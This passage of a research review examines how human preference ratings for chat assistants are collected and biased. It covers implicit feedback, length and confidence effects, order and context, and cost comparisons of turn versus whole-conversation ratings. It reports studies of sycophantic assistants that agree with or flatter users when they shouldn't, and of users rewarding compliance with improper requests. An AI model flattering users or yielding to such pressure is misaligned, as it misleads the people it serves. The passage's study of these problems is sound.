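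Outside raters judge better when they know more about the subject than the user does. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both personas offered more comfort than the default. But the friend more often agreed with the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist more often suggested another way of seeing it.

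Clinically trained raters and ordinary crowdworkers then looked for replies that endorsed the poster's view. By majority vote, the crowdworkers caught only 60% of the cases that both clinical raters had marked, and wrongly flagged 14% of the replies that contained no endorsement. The crowdworkers also rated the personas as about equally helpful.

One argument for outside raters is that they have less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at someone else. The crowdworkers had no stake in these stories and still missed much of the endorsement, so being an outsider doesn't seem to be enough without training. The people who wrote the posts never saw the replies, but they might have found the endorsement even harder to notice because it took their side. This is one reason to be careful with thumbs-up data from users.

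It makes sense to ask users whether a reply fits their goal and experts whether its content is sound. Much public preference data, however, comes from crowdworkers who know neither the user's goal nor the subject, and so are poorly placed to answer either question.

### Reading the next message

The user's next message seems to reveal the user's own judgment without anyone having to ask for it. Early methods used crude signals. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used whether the user replied, how long the reply was, and what sentiment or emotion it expressed. Such signals are easy to misread. In early tests on text alone, Ghazarian and colleagues found that their software counted a plain "no" as negative even when the user was just answering the chatbot's question.

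Language models can read a user's next message in context. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, pointing out an error without explaining, asking for something the reply should have included, and saying that the reply was good. One of the researchers went through 300 public conversations, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 such reactions, only nine of them positive, in 77 of the remaining 223.

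They then had a language model, Mixtral, search the same conversations using the five definitions. It found 58 of the 101 reactions the researcher had marked and flagged another 76 passages. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of these 76 debatable rather than plainly wrong. When they left out the definitions and asked the model for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693, none of which matched the researcher's.

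Estimates of how often users give feedback differ enormously, even for the same data. Three teams studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of its conversations with more than one turn.
- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, classified 10,000 follow-up messages as 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.
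- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations by hand and counted feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

The teams define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues, who used the same five kinds of feedback as Don-Yehiya, treat a request to add a label to a chart, for example, as a sign that the first answer fell short. Peng and colleagues treat a related follow-up question as a sign of interest, and so as mildly positive.

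Suppose the tenant reads the furious letter and asks how to send it. One team could record that the reply left out something the tenant needed, and the other that the tenant was pleased. Instructions for doubtful cases also differ. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) prompts its model to "lean towards negative if it sounds neutral", while Peng and colleagues had their model label unclear messages as neutral. A label read from the next message is therefore still a third party's judgment of the user's reaction, and the third party is usually a language model.

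Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates what users prefer from whether they do anything that shows it, such as copying the reply. In the simplest case, where people copy only replies they like,

P(user copies the reply) = P(user likes it) × P(user copies it, given that they like it)

Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer but only 5% of those copy it, because the rest read it and leave. Then 4% of all users copy the answer. If 40% like a draft email and half of those copy it, 20% of all users copy the email. A developer who treats copying as approval would rank the email far above the answer, although half as many people liked it.

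Users who get what they need at once also have little reason to write again, so next messages probably overrepresent replies that went wrong. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that satisfaction in 378 coding conversations fell as the conversations grew longer and turned to fixing errors. A developer who learns mainly from long conversations will see many attempts to fix errors and few answers that worked the first time.

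### What training on reactions achieved

Noisy labels can still be useful in large numbers. Ghazarian and colleagues trained one model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message and another to predict annotators' marks, both on spoken conversations. The sentiment model had far more conversations to learn from, about 6,200 against 500, because its labels needed no annotators. On ConTurE, the written conversations that crowdworkers had rated turn by turn, the sentiment model's scores correlated at 0.34 with the crowdworkers' ratings, and the other model's at about zero. On spoken conversations like those in its training data, the model trained on annotators' marks did better, with a correlation of 0.29 against 0.15.

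Training an assistant on such labels has given less clear results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 8,400 replies that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained version in 77% of comparisons. But the original model had only been trained to predict text, so almost any training on chat replies might have helped. To test this, the researchers trained the original model on the same number of randomly chosen replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, that version beat the original in 75% of comparisons and the version trained on praised replies did so in 78%, so choosing praised replies added very little.

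Shi and colleagues built training pairs from users' complaints instead. When a user was dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what they seemed to want and wrote a new reply to match. The new reply was labelled as preferred and the one that had drawn the complaint as rejected. The user did reject the original reply but never saw the new one, so it is only a guess that they would have preferred it.

To find out whether the users' complaints added anything, they also trained the same three small models on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote two replies and picked the better one. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares replies and corrects for length, Phi 3's win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with the users' complaints and to 32.5% with UltraFeedback. Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback. When each model wrote its own training replies instead of using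 GPT-4's, all three did better with the complaints, by between one and four points. So the complaints probably helped a little, but most of the improvement would have come without them.

Liu and colleagues found that complaints can also make a model worse. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained the small model Vicuna-7B on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaint helped. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, Vicuna scored 26.0 before this training. The rewrites from scratch raised its score to about 28, but those that used the complaint lowered it to 24.5 with one set of conversations and 23.4 with another.

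The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Complaints didn't help locate the assistant's weak points on this benchmark either. Training on rewrites of randomly chosen replies worked slightly better than training on rewrites of replies that users had complained about.

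Results from 2026 are more encouraging. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labels extracted from WildChat, with no comparisons by annotators. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length and pick the correct reply, it scored 69.7, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. It did worse on RewardBench, an older and broader test, scoring 86.0 against 95.1 for the best. With the number of labels held fixed, the model improved when they came from ten times as many users. We would expect this if each user's judgments partly reflect personal taste, which averages out across many users.

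Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't extract labels at all. Their method gives the model the user's next message and checks how likely it would now be to write each word of its earlier reply. The training signal for a word is

log [ P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

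In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a whole sentence, and repeats the instruction. Once that repeated instruction is in its context, the model assigns the extra words a much lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the training signal is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it. This method avoids classifying messages as positive or negative, but it depends on the model interpreting the user's meaning correctly.

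Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 modestly, from 49.3 to 51.9, and its scores on the other tests slightly. Training on a random selection of conversations raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 50.7 and slightly lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained over eight points on AlpacaEval 2 but also did worse on the hard prompts.

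Because the method learns from each user's messages, it can also adapt to one person's taste, which no general rating can do. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference flipped, the model soon adapted. Real users may be harder to learn from than a simulated one with a fixed list of likes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which combines feedback in real conversations with each user's long-term history, also reports clear gains in results measured user by user.

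An assistant that adapts to its users can also learn things from them that it shouldn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell a well-meant correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised an assistant for going along with an improper request, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining when the assistant had rightly refused.

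Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 labels where a user had objected to a justified refusal, about 0.3% of the final dataset. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right. Without them, it did so in only 28.5%, although it was better at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests. The users' complaints may have accurately reported their dissatisfaction, but deciding which refusals were justified took a separate judgment, made here by a language model.

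## What sways a rater apart from the worth of the reply?

Raters react to features that have little to do with a reply's worth, such as its length or confident tone. If most raters share a bias, adding more raters won't correct it, so developers need to know how large these effects are and what reduces them.

### Length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had crowdworkers rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Longer replies got higher scores, up to the point where they began to repeat themselves. This doesn't prove that raters are biased toward length, because a longer reply often contains more useful content.

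In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model pad replies with redundant phrases to separate length from content. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly preferred the version without the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice), while reward models had a clear tendency to score the exaggerated version higher (+0.36).

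So people can discount padding when little else differs between two replies, but the reward models often can't. One likely reason is that the models learn from ordinary comparisons, in which many things differ at once. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these models, the reply with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Lists often make an answer clearer, but a model can learn from these comparisons to favor lists even when they don't.

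Length is a poor guide to accuracy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in those of around 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has nearly five times as many correct facts and more than eight times as many errors. A rater who doesn't check the facts will notice the additional information but not the additional errors.

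As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. Their reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of the test pairs, while scores on RewardBench held steady. This corrects the reward model but not the raters, which may be enough for length, since software can count it. Lambert also considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce in training than a taste for flattery.

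Length may matter more when raters judge whole conversations. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked medical conversations, and responses twice as long ranked 1.66 places higher in two-turn conversations, 3.00 places higher in six-turn ones and 2.70 places higher in eight-turn ones. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length is one of the features on which language-model judges differ most from people. Smith and colleagues' comparison of BlenderBot chatbots with longer and shorter replies, described in the next section, comes closer to testing this with human raters.

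### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to notice. They gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if they were experts. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

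| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative replies had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The researchers checked only about 60 replies per instruction, so their figures are rough, and they don't consider themselves unbiased. But even if the true error rates were identical, the crowdworkers' judgments would still have varied with the tone. Complex vocabulary did not significantly change how many errors they reported.

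Replies that sounded more confident also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this may be deserved, since a correct answer warrants a confident tone. But at the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, so a developer can improve rated quality without raising assertiveness as much.

Asking raters about specific faults did not solve the problem here. These crowdworkers were asked specifically about factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression that affects all their other judgments. To test whether raters could answer each question separately, the researchers sometimes showed them a reply that the model had written to a different prompt. Such a reply is irrelevant, but its facts should be no worse than usual. The crowdworkers still reported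 more factual errors and contradictions in these replies.

Asking raters specific questions also changes the overall score they give. When crowdworkers had just gone through a list of errors, their overall ratings followed those errors more closely than did the ratings of people who never saw the list. A developer may want this if the list contains the errors that matter.

Scoring with a detailed checklist can even be less accurate than simply choosing the better of two pieces. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality on 30 tasks. Practising lawyers judged the work both by scoring it against task-specific criteria and by choosing the better of two pieces. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as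 scoring.

That result depends a lot on averaging. Individual choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and individual pairs of scores did so 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria may also have missed what the prompts changed about the work. Even so, the experiment shows that more specific questions can make judgments less valid, even though they raised agreement in *Safe RLHF*.

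Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, but they didn't test this. Higher agreement, as in *HelpSteer2*, wouldn't show that training had worked. A better test would plant known errors in confident replies and count how many the raters find before and after training.

Hosking and colleagues tested only single replies, so their experiment doesn't show whether confidence misleads raters as much across a whole conversation. A later turn might expose the mistake, as when the tenant reports that there is no thirty-day deadline. But if nobody questions the deadline, a rater who reads the whole conversation could just as easily end up trusting that deadline more.

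### Agreement with the rater

People also tend to prefer replies that take their side. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters the user when it shouldn't. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this behavior in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice.

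Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of whether a reply won, though truthfulness helped too. In this dataset the rater had written the user's messages, so the user's views were the rater's own. With everything else equal, no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

Replies are often right to agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic grader to record how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The study covered the Anthropic data, votes from the public chatbot arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected reply did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%,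 a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in the arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. The worrying cases are those where the user was wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

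Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, which may explain why they tend to prefer replies that agree with them. But the three datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the replies, so we can't attribute the gaps to the raters alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed.

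Another possible remedy is to let someone other than the user do the rating. Lambert lists this as an open question and attributes it to the researcher John Schulman. But the conversation then can't continue in real time, because the person writing the messages has to wait for someone else to choose the reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested outside raters on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 replies defending it and used a preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply. The raters, who were crowdworkers, compared that reply with one that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

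These crowdworkers couldn't use the internet, but Hosking and colleagues' raters could and still missed most of the errors in confident replies. Just telling raters to look things up therefore isn't enough. Neither team compared raters with and without help, so we can't tell from these results how much fact-checking tools would add.

People also seem to like flattery only up to a point. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people single replies to descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. The replies ranged from critical to glorifying. Trust in the assistant and its perceived competence rose with the level of support, then fell when the praise became excessive.

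Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar when users rated whole conversations. They tested GPT-5.4-mini in its default form and with three personas. They assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of these four versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails from one. On a separate test in which a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first got 81.9% of answers right, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Users nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

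People seem to prefer replies that agree with them even after a longer exchange. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in a study with hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. The two studies differed in more than length, so they don't cleanly compare single turns with conversations, but they suggest that asking for one rating at the end of a conversation won't remove this preference.

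### How much of the conversation the rater sees

Someone judging a single turn may see it alone, with a summary of what came before, or with the full history. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) measured how this choice changes the labels. The replies came from 40 typed conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three crowdworkers judged each reply's relevance to the request, and three judged its usefulness. The usefulness raters also saw the user's next message.

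| Context shown | Agreement on relevance (kappa) | Agreement on usefulness (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the earlier conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of the earlier conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters without context gave more positive labels, apparently because they had no reason to object. Recommending a comedy looks fine to a rater who doesn't know the user asked for horror. This bias particularly affects ratings of single turns, since someone rating a whole conversation has read the request.

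Seeing the conversation history changed the labels raters gave as well as how much they agreed. Labels given without the history matched those given with the full history 61% of the time for relevance, but only 15% of the time for usefulness. Usefulness had three possible labels, so choosing evenly at random would have produced a match about a third of the time. The much lower match rate suggests that the history pushed many labels in one direction, although 40 replies are too few to measure this precisely.

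More context did not always help, as raters agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full history. Siro and colleagues attribute this to mixed signals. For instance, the system might recommend a film that had already come up, and the user might reply that they would watch it. Raters who knew about the repetition had a reason to mark the recommendation down, but the user's reply was a reason to mark it up.

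Showing the user's first request gave the highest agreement on both questions and added very little reading. It worked partly because people in these conversations rarely changed their minds about what kind of film they wanted. But in the deposit dispute, the tenant first asked for something that would make the landlord pay. If the tenant mentions three messages later that they will need a reference, a rater who sees only the first request will miss the most important fact.

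Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the users who were looking for films, so they couldn't tell which amount of context brought raters closest to what those users thought. They warn that the label raters agreed on after seeing the first request may not always have been the right one. The conversations were also short, with 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each. A conversation with a modern assistant takes much longer to read in full, which makes a short substitute more tempting and probably more likely to leave something out.

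### Order

If raters favour whichever reply they see first, the Bradley-Terry formula needs an extra term, b, for the advantage of coming first:

P(a rater picks A, shown first) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A) − b))

With b at 0.5, the first of two equally good replies wins 62% of the time. A developer who always showed the new model's reply first would mistake this advantage for an improvement. Showing each reply first half the time removes the advantage on average. A reply that is better by one point wins 82% of the time when shown first and 62% when shown second, for an average of 72%, close to the 73% it would get from unbiased raters. The individual labels are still noisier than they need to be. Showing the same pair in both orders would reveal which choices depended on the order.

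*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared assistants over whole conversations. After talking briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 500 people chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. They were no more likely than chance to choose the one they had tried first, but with 500 people the test could easily have missed an advantage of three or four percentage points for going first.

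Lambert notes that the opening of a reply can have an outsized effect on which reply raters prefer. Swapping the replies' positions on the screen doesn't correct for this, because a polished first sentence still comes first in its reply.

### Fatigue and drift

When rating turn by turn, the rater has to make many judgments and remember the conversation so far. Siro and colleagues warn that this can tire people in long conversations, but they didn't measure it. Rating only a few turns reduces the work but brings back the problem of missing context. Labeling a whole conversation takes only one judgment, but the rater still has to read everything first, so it isn't obvious which task is more tiring.

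Drift is a lasting shift in how people rate, unlike random inconsistency. The changes of mind in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* don't by themselves show drift, because they could have gone in all directions. To detect drift, a developer can mix the same few replies into every batch and see whether their average score moves. If raters only become stricter, their choices between two replies won't change, but those choices will drift if raters start to care about different things, for instance if tired raters begin to pick whichever reply looks more complete.

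Companies that buy preference data expect the early labels to be worse. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which the first weeks are for calibration and the buyer throws out a larger share of the early batches. He also asks whether rating replies all day changes what people prefer. If it does, experienced raters could come to agree more with one another while becoming less like ordinary users.

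Changing the raters can shift scores too. Gong and colleagues replaced their main judge, a Gemini model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 46 conversations. Average turn scores for empathy, persona fit and human-likeness fell by 11 to 13 points out of 100, while satisfaction with the whole conversation fell by only 1.8. The turn scores and the overall score answered different questions, so this is only weak evidence that whole-conversation ratings are more stable. The averages also hide large differences between assistants, since the empathy score for one fell by 61 points and for another rose by 31. To learn whether people's turn ratings are equally sensitive to a change of raters, researchers would need to give two groups the same conversations and ask both the same question about each turn and about the whole.

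## Do turn ratings or whole-conversation ratings tell more for the money?

In two 2022 studies, people judged the same chatbots both turn by turn and over whole conversations, and the researchers recorded how long each method took. Which method gave more information for the money depended on what was wrong with the weaker chatbot and on how many questions the researchers asked about each reply.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

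Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants that they expected to do worse. One was the same model without a rule that made its replies at least 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Another had only 90 million parameters. The third was trained on Reddit discussions but not further trained on conversations, so its replies often made little sense in context.

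Crowdworkers played invented characters in chats of six messages per side. They judged the chatbots in five ways:

- At each turn, they chose between two replies, one from each chatbot, and the chat continued from their choice.
- They read two complete conversations between a person and a chatbot and chose the better chatbot.
- They did the same with conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself.
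- They chatted with one chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting.
- At the end of that same chat, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

The table shows how often the full BlenderBot beat each variant when workers judged which one they preferred. For the last two methods, the researchers repeatedly sampled the two chatbots' ratings and counted how often BlenderBot scored higher.

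| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparing chatbots' talks with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking single replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating one whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing at each turn was by far the best way to expose the incoherent Reddit model. Smith and colleagues suspect that nonsensical replies are more obvious to someone in the middle of a chat than to someone reading a finished log.

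But the 93% exaggerates the advantage of turn ratings. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won most of the turns from the second to the sixth. BlenderBot won 82% of the individual choices in those turns, or 80% if the first turn is included. Five independent choices at 82% would give it a majority 96% of the time, so counting majorities explains most of the rise from 82% to 93%. Measured by individual choices, the lead of turn ratings over the 70% for whole conversations is 10 to 12 points rather than 23.

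Whole conversations seemed to show the subtler difference in model size better, but the evidence is thin. The majority count rests on roughly 38 conversations per comparison, so its margin of error is about 16 points either way, and 49% and 56% could easily reflect the same underlying preference. The researchers also asked which chatbot sounded more human and which was more interesting. On all three questions, comparing whole conversations favoured the larger model more than choosing turn by turn did, and the final rating favoured it more than the marks on single replies did. This consistency makes a small advantage for whole conversations plausible.

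One reason may be that trivial details sway people's choices between single turns. The larger model won only 26% of the preference choices on the first turn, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small one. A missing greeting would hardly affect how people rate the whole conversation after six turns.

### How many hours a difference costs

The two main methods cost almost the same. Choosing turn by turn took an average of 5.73 worker-hours per pair of chatbots and question, and comparing whole conversations took 6.03. What matters for the budget is how many judgments a method needs before a difference stands out from chance. If the better chatbot wins a share p of the judgments, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

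n = (0.98 + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The bottom of the fraction matters most. Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments.

Dividing the hours by the number of judgments gives about 107 seconds for each usable turn choice (leaving out the first turn) and 67 seconds for each comparison of whole conversations. With the individual turn choices instead of the majority count, the formula gives these rough costs:

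| BlenderBot against | Turn choices: win rate | Judgments and time needed | Whole conversations: win rate | Judgments and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 67% | 66, or 2 hours | 77% | 25, or half an hour |
| Smaller model | 52% | 4,900, or 146 hours | 56% | 540, or 10 hours |
| Reddit model | 82% | 17, or half an hour | 70% | 47, or 50 minutes |

The middle row is very uncertain, because a true win rate two points higher or lower would change the estimated hours severalfold. The calculation also treats turns from the same conversation as independent, which makes turn choices look more efficient than they are, and it may leave out the time workers spent producing the conversations that others compared. Still, it shows that the choice of method matters little when a chatbot is obviously broken and a great deal when two chatbots are close in quality.

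In the shorter-replies comparison, people who judged whole conversations favored length no more than single-turn preferences would predict. They chose the chatbot with longer replies 77% of the time, compared with 67% for single turns. If someone had a 67% chance of preferring the longer reply at each of five turns, and chose the chatbot they had preferred at most of them, they would choose the one with longer replies about 80% of the time.

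When workers saw only one chatbot at a time, the advantage of longer replies almost disappeared, at 55% and 58%. Smith and colleagues think seeing both chatbots side by side makes the difference in length more noticeable. Workers who chose the longer replies often called them detailed or informative, while others praised the shorter ones as simple or direct. The side-by-side preference for longer replies could reflect a real benefit or a bias, depending on which workers were right.

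Rating one chatbot at a time took 4.39 hours per chatbot and answered all three questions at both levels. Two chatbots therefore took about nine hours, compared with 17 hours for three rounds of turn choices. However, the scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, so the researchers had to test all the chatbots at once. A developer can't safely compare this month's ratings of a new model with last month's ratings of the old one.

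The number of options at each turn also affects the cost. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) estimated that detecting a ten-point advantage between two chatbots would take 196 turns if people had to pick the better reply and 667 if they could also approve both or neither. At $0.60 to $1 for a conversation of about ten turns, that is roughly $12 to $20 against $42 to $70. However, the cheaper method can make two similar chatbots look more different than they are, because people must pick a winner even when both replies are equally good or bad.

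### Forty labels for each conversation

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected many more labels on longer conversations. Their students held 400 conversations with four chatbots of the time. The conversations averaged 30 messages, about 15 of them from the chatbot. The students rated their own conversations. Paid annotators who had not taken part then gave each conversation 40 labels, and a second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations to measure agreement.

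Of the 40 labels, 24 covered the same eight qualities, such as relevance, consistency and overall quality, in three ways. Annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5, rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and compared it with another conversation. The other 16 were yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier, ignored the user, or got a fact wrong. Finch and colleagues call this yes-or-no method ABC-Eval, for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation.

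Annotators agreed about as much on ratings of turns as on ratings of whole conversations. They agreed more on most of the yes-or-no questions than on most of the ratings and comparisons, probably in part because they had to pass a practice session of three conversations, with feedback, before answering each set of yes-or-no questions. In an early trial, Finch and colleagues had asked for too many labels at once. After they split the work into smaller tasks, Krippendorff's alpha among graduate annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the two trials used different conversations.

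The yes-or-no answers also explained the students' own ratings better than the other methods did, and comparisons of whole conversations explained them worst. A lack of empathy, irrelevance and contradictions went with low ratings, while displays of knowledge made little difference. This is some evidence that the yes-or-no answers are valid, because the students had taken part in the conversations and the annotators had not.

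The methods differed greatly in cost. The last column of the table shows how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each method could tell apart on overall quality, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 pairs of conversations. ABC-Eval has no question about overall quality, but its question about factual errors distinguished all six pairs, and its question about self-contradiction distinguished five.

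| Method | Median time | Pairs distinguished on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a whole conversation, eight qualities | 2.8 minutes | 1 of 6 |
| Comparing two whole conversations, eight qualities | 4.4 minutes | 1 of 6 |
| Rating every reply, eight qualities | 19.9 minutes | 4 of 6 |
| Final set of yes-or-no questions on every reply | 15.2 minutes | – |

Finch and colleagues conclude that rating whole conversations may still be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, and that yes-or-no questions are better for finding out what is wrong. The advice about yes-or-no questions seems right. The conclusion about cost is less convincing, because the 19.9 minutes for turn ratings covers eight passes through each conversation, one for each quality, at about two and a half minutes a pass. When annotators rated whole conversations, they rated all eight qualities in a single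 pass.

A developer who wants only one overall score would pay nearly the same for either method. Finch and colleagues paid $0.70 per conversation for rating every reply on one quality and $0.60 for rating the whole conversation on all eight. On the overall score, turn ratings distinguished four pairs of chatbots, while whole-conversation ratings distinguished one. Across all eight qualities, turn ratings found 26 of 48 possible differences, whole-conversation ratings found 18, and comparisons found six. Whole-conversation ratings did better on emotional understanding, where they distinguished three pairs and turn ratings only one.

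Turn ratings have this edge partly because one conversation yields about 15 of them. They aren't worth 15 independent ratings, since a dull conversation tends to be dull throughout and the same annotator scores all of it. If m scores from one conversation correlate with each other at ρ, they carry as much information about the chatbot as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With 15 scores and a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, that is about three. Three ratings for nearly the price of one is still a good deal, but distinguishing more chatbots doesn't prove that a method ranks them as users would.

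Whole-conversation comparisons did poorly in Finch and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found them useful. The difference may be due to the number of judgments, since Finch and colleagues had 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots and Smith and colleagues had about 324. By the formula above, 32 comparisons are enough only if one chatbot wins about three-quarters of the time.

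### What else goes into the bill

Someone also has to hold the conversation, which took the students a median of eight minutes. Including that time, a whole-conversation rating takes about 11 minutes and a full set of turn ratings takes 28, so the sevenfold difference in rating time shrinks to a factor of about 2.6. A team testing an unreleased model has to spend this extra time, while a company with plenty of logs from real users can rate those instead.

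Skilled annotators also cost more. Finch and colleagues first tried students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers at $10 an hour. After two weeks, neither group had finished the yes-or-no questions for even five conversations, because few students took part and few Turk workers passed the practice sessions. The annotators who could do the work cost $20 an hour.

Cheap turn ratings can also be unreliable. In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) had three workers rate every turn from 1 to 5 and paid each worker 15 cents per turn, or $4.50 in total for a ten-turn conversation. The typical correlation between two workers' ratings was only 0.40.

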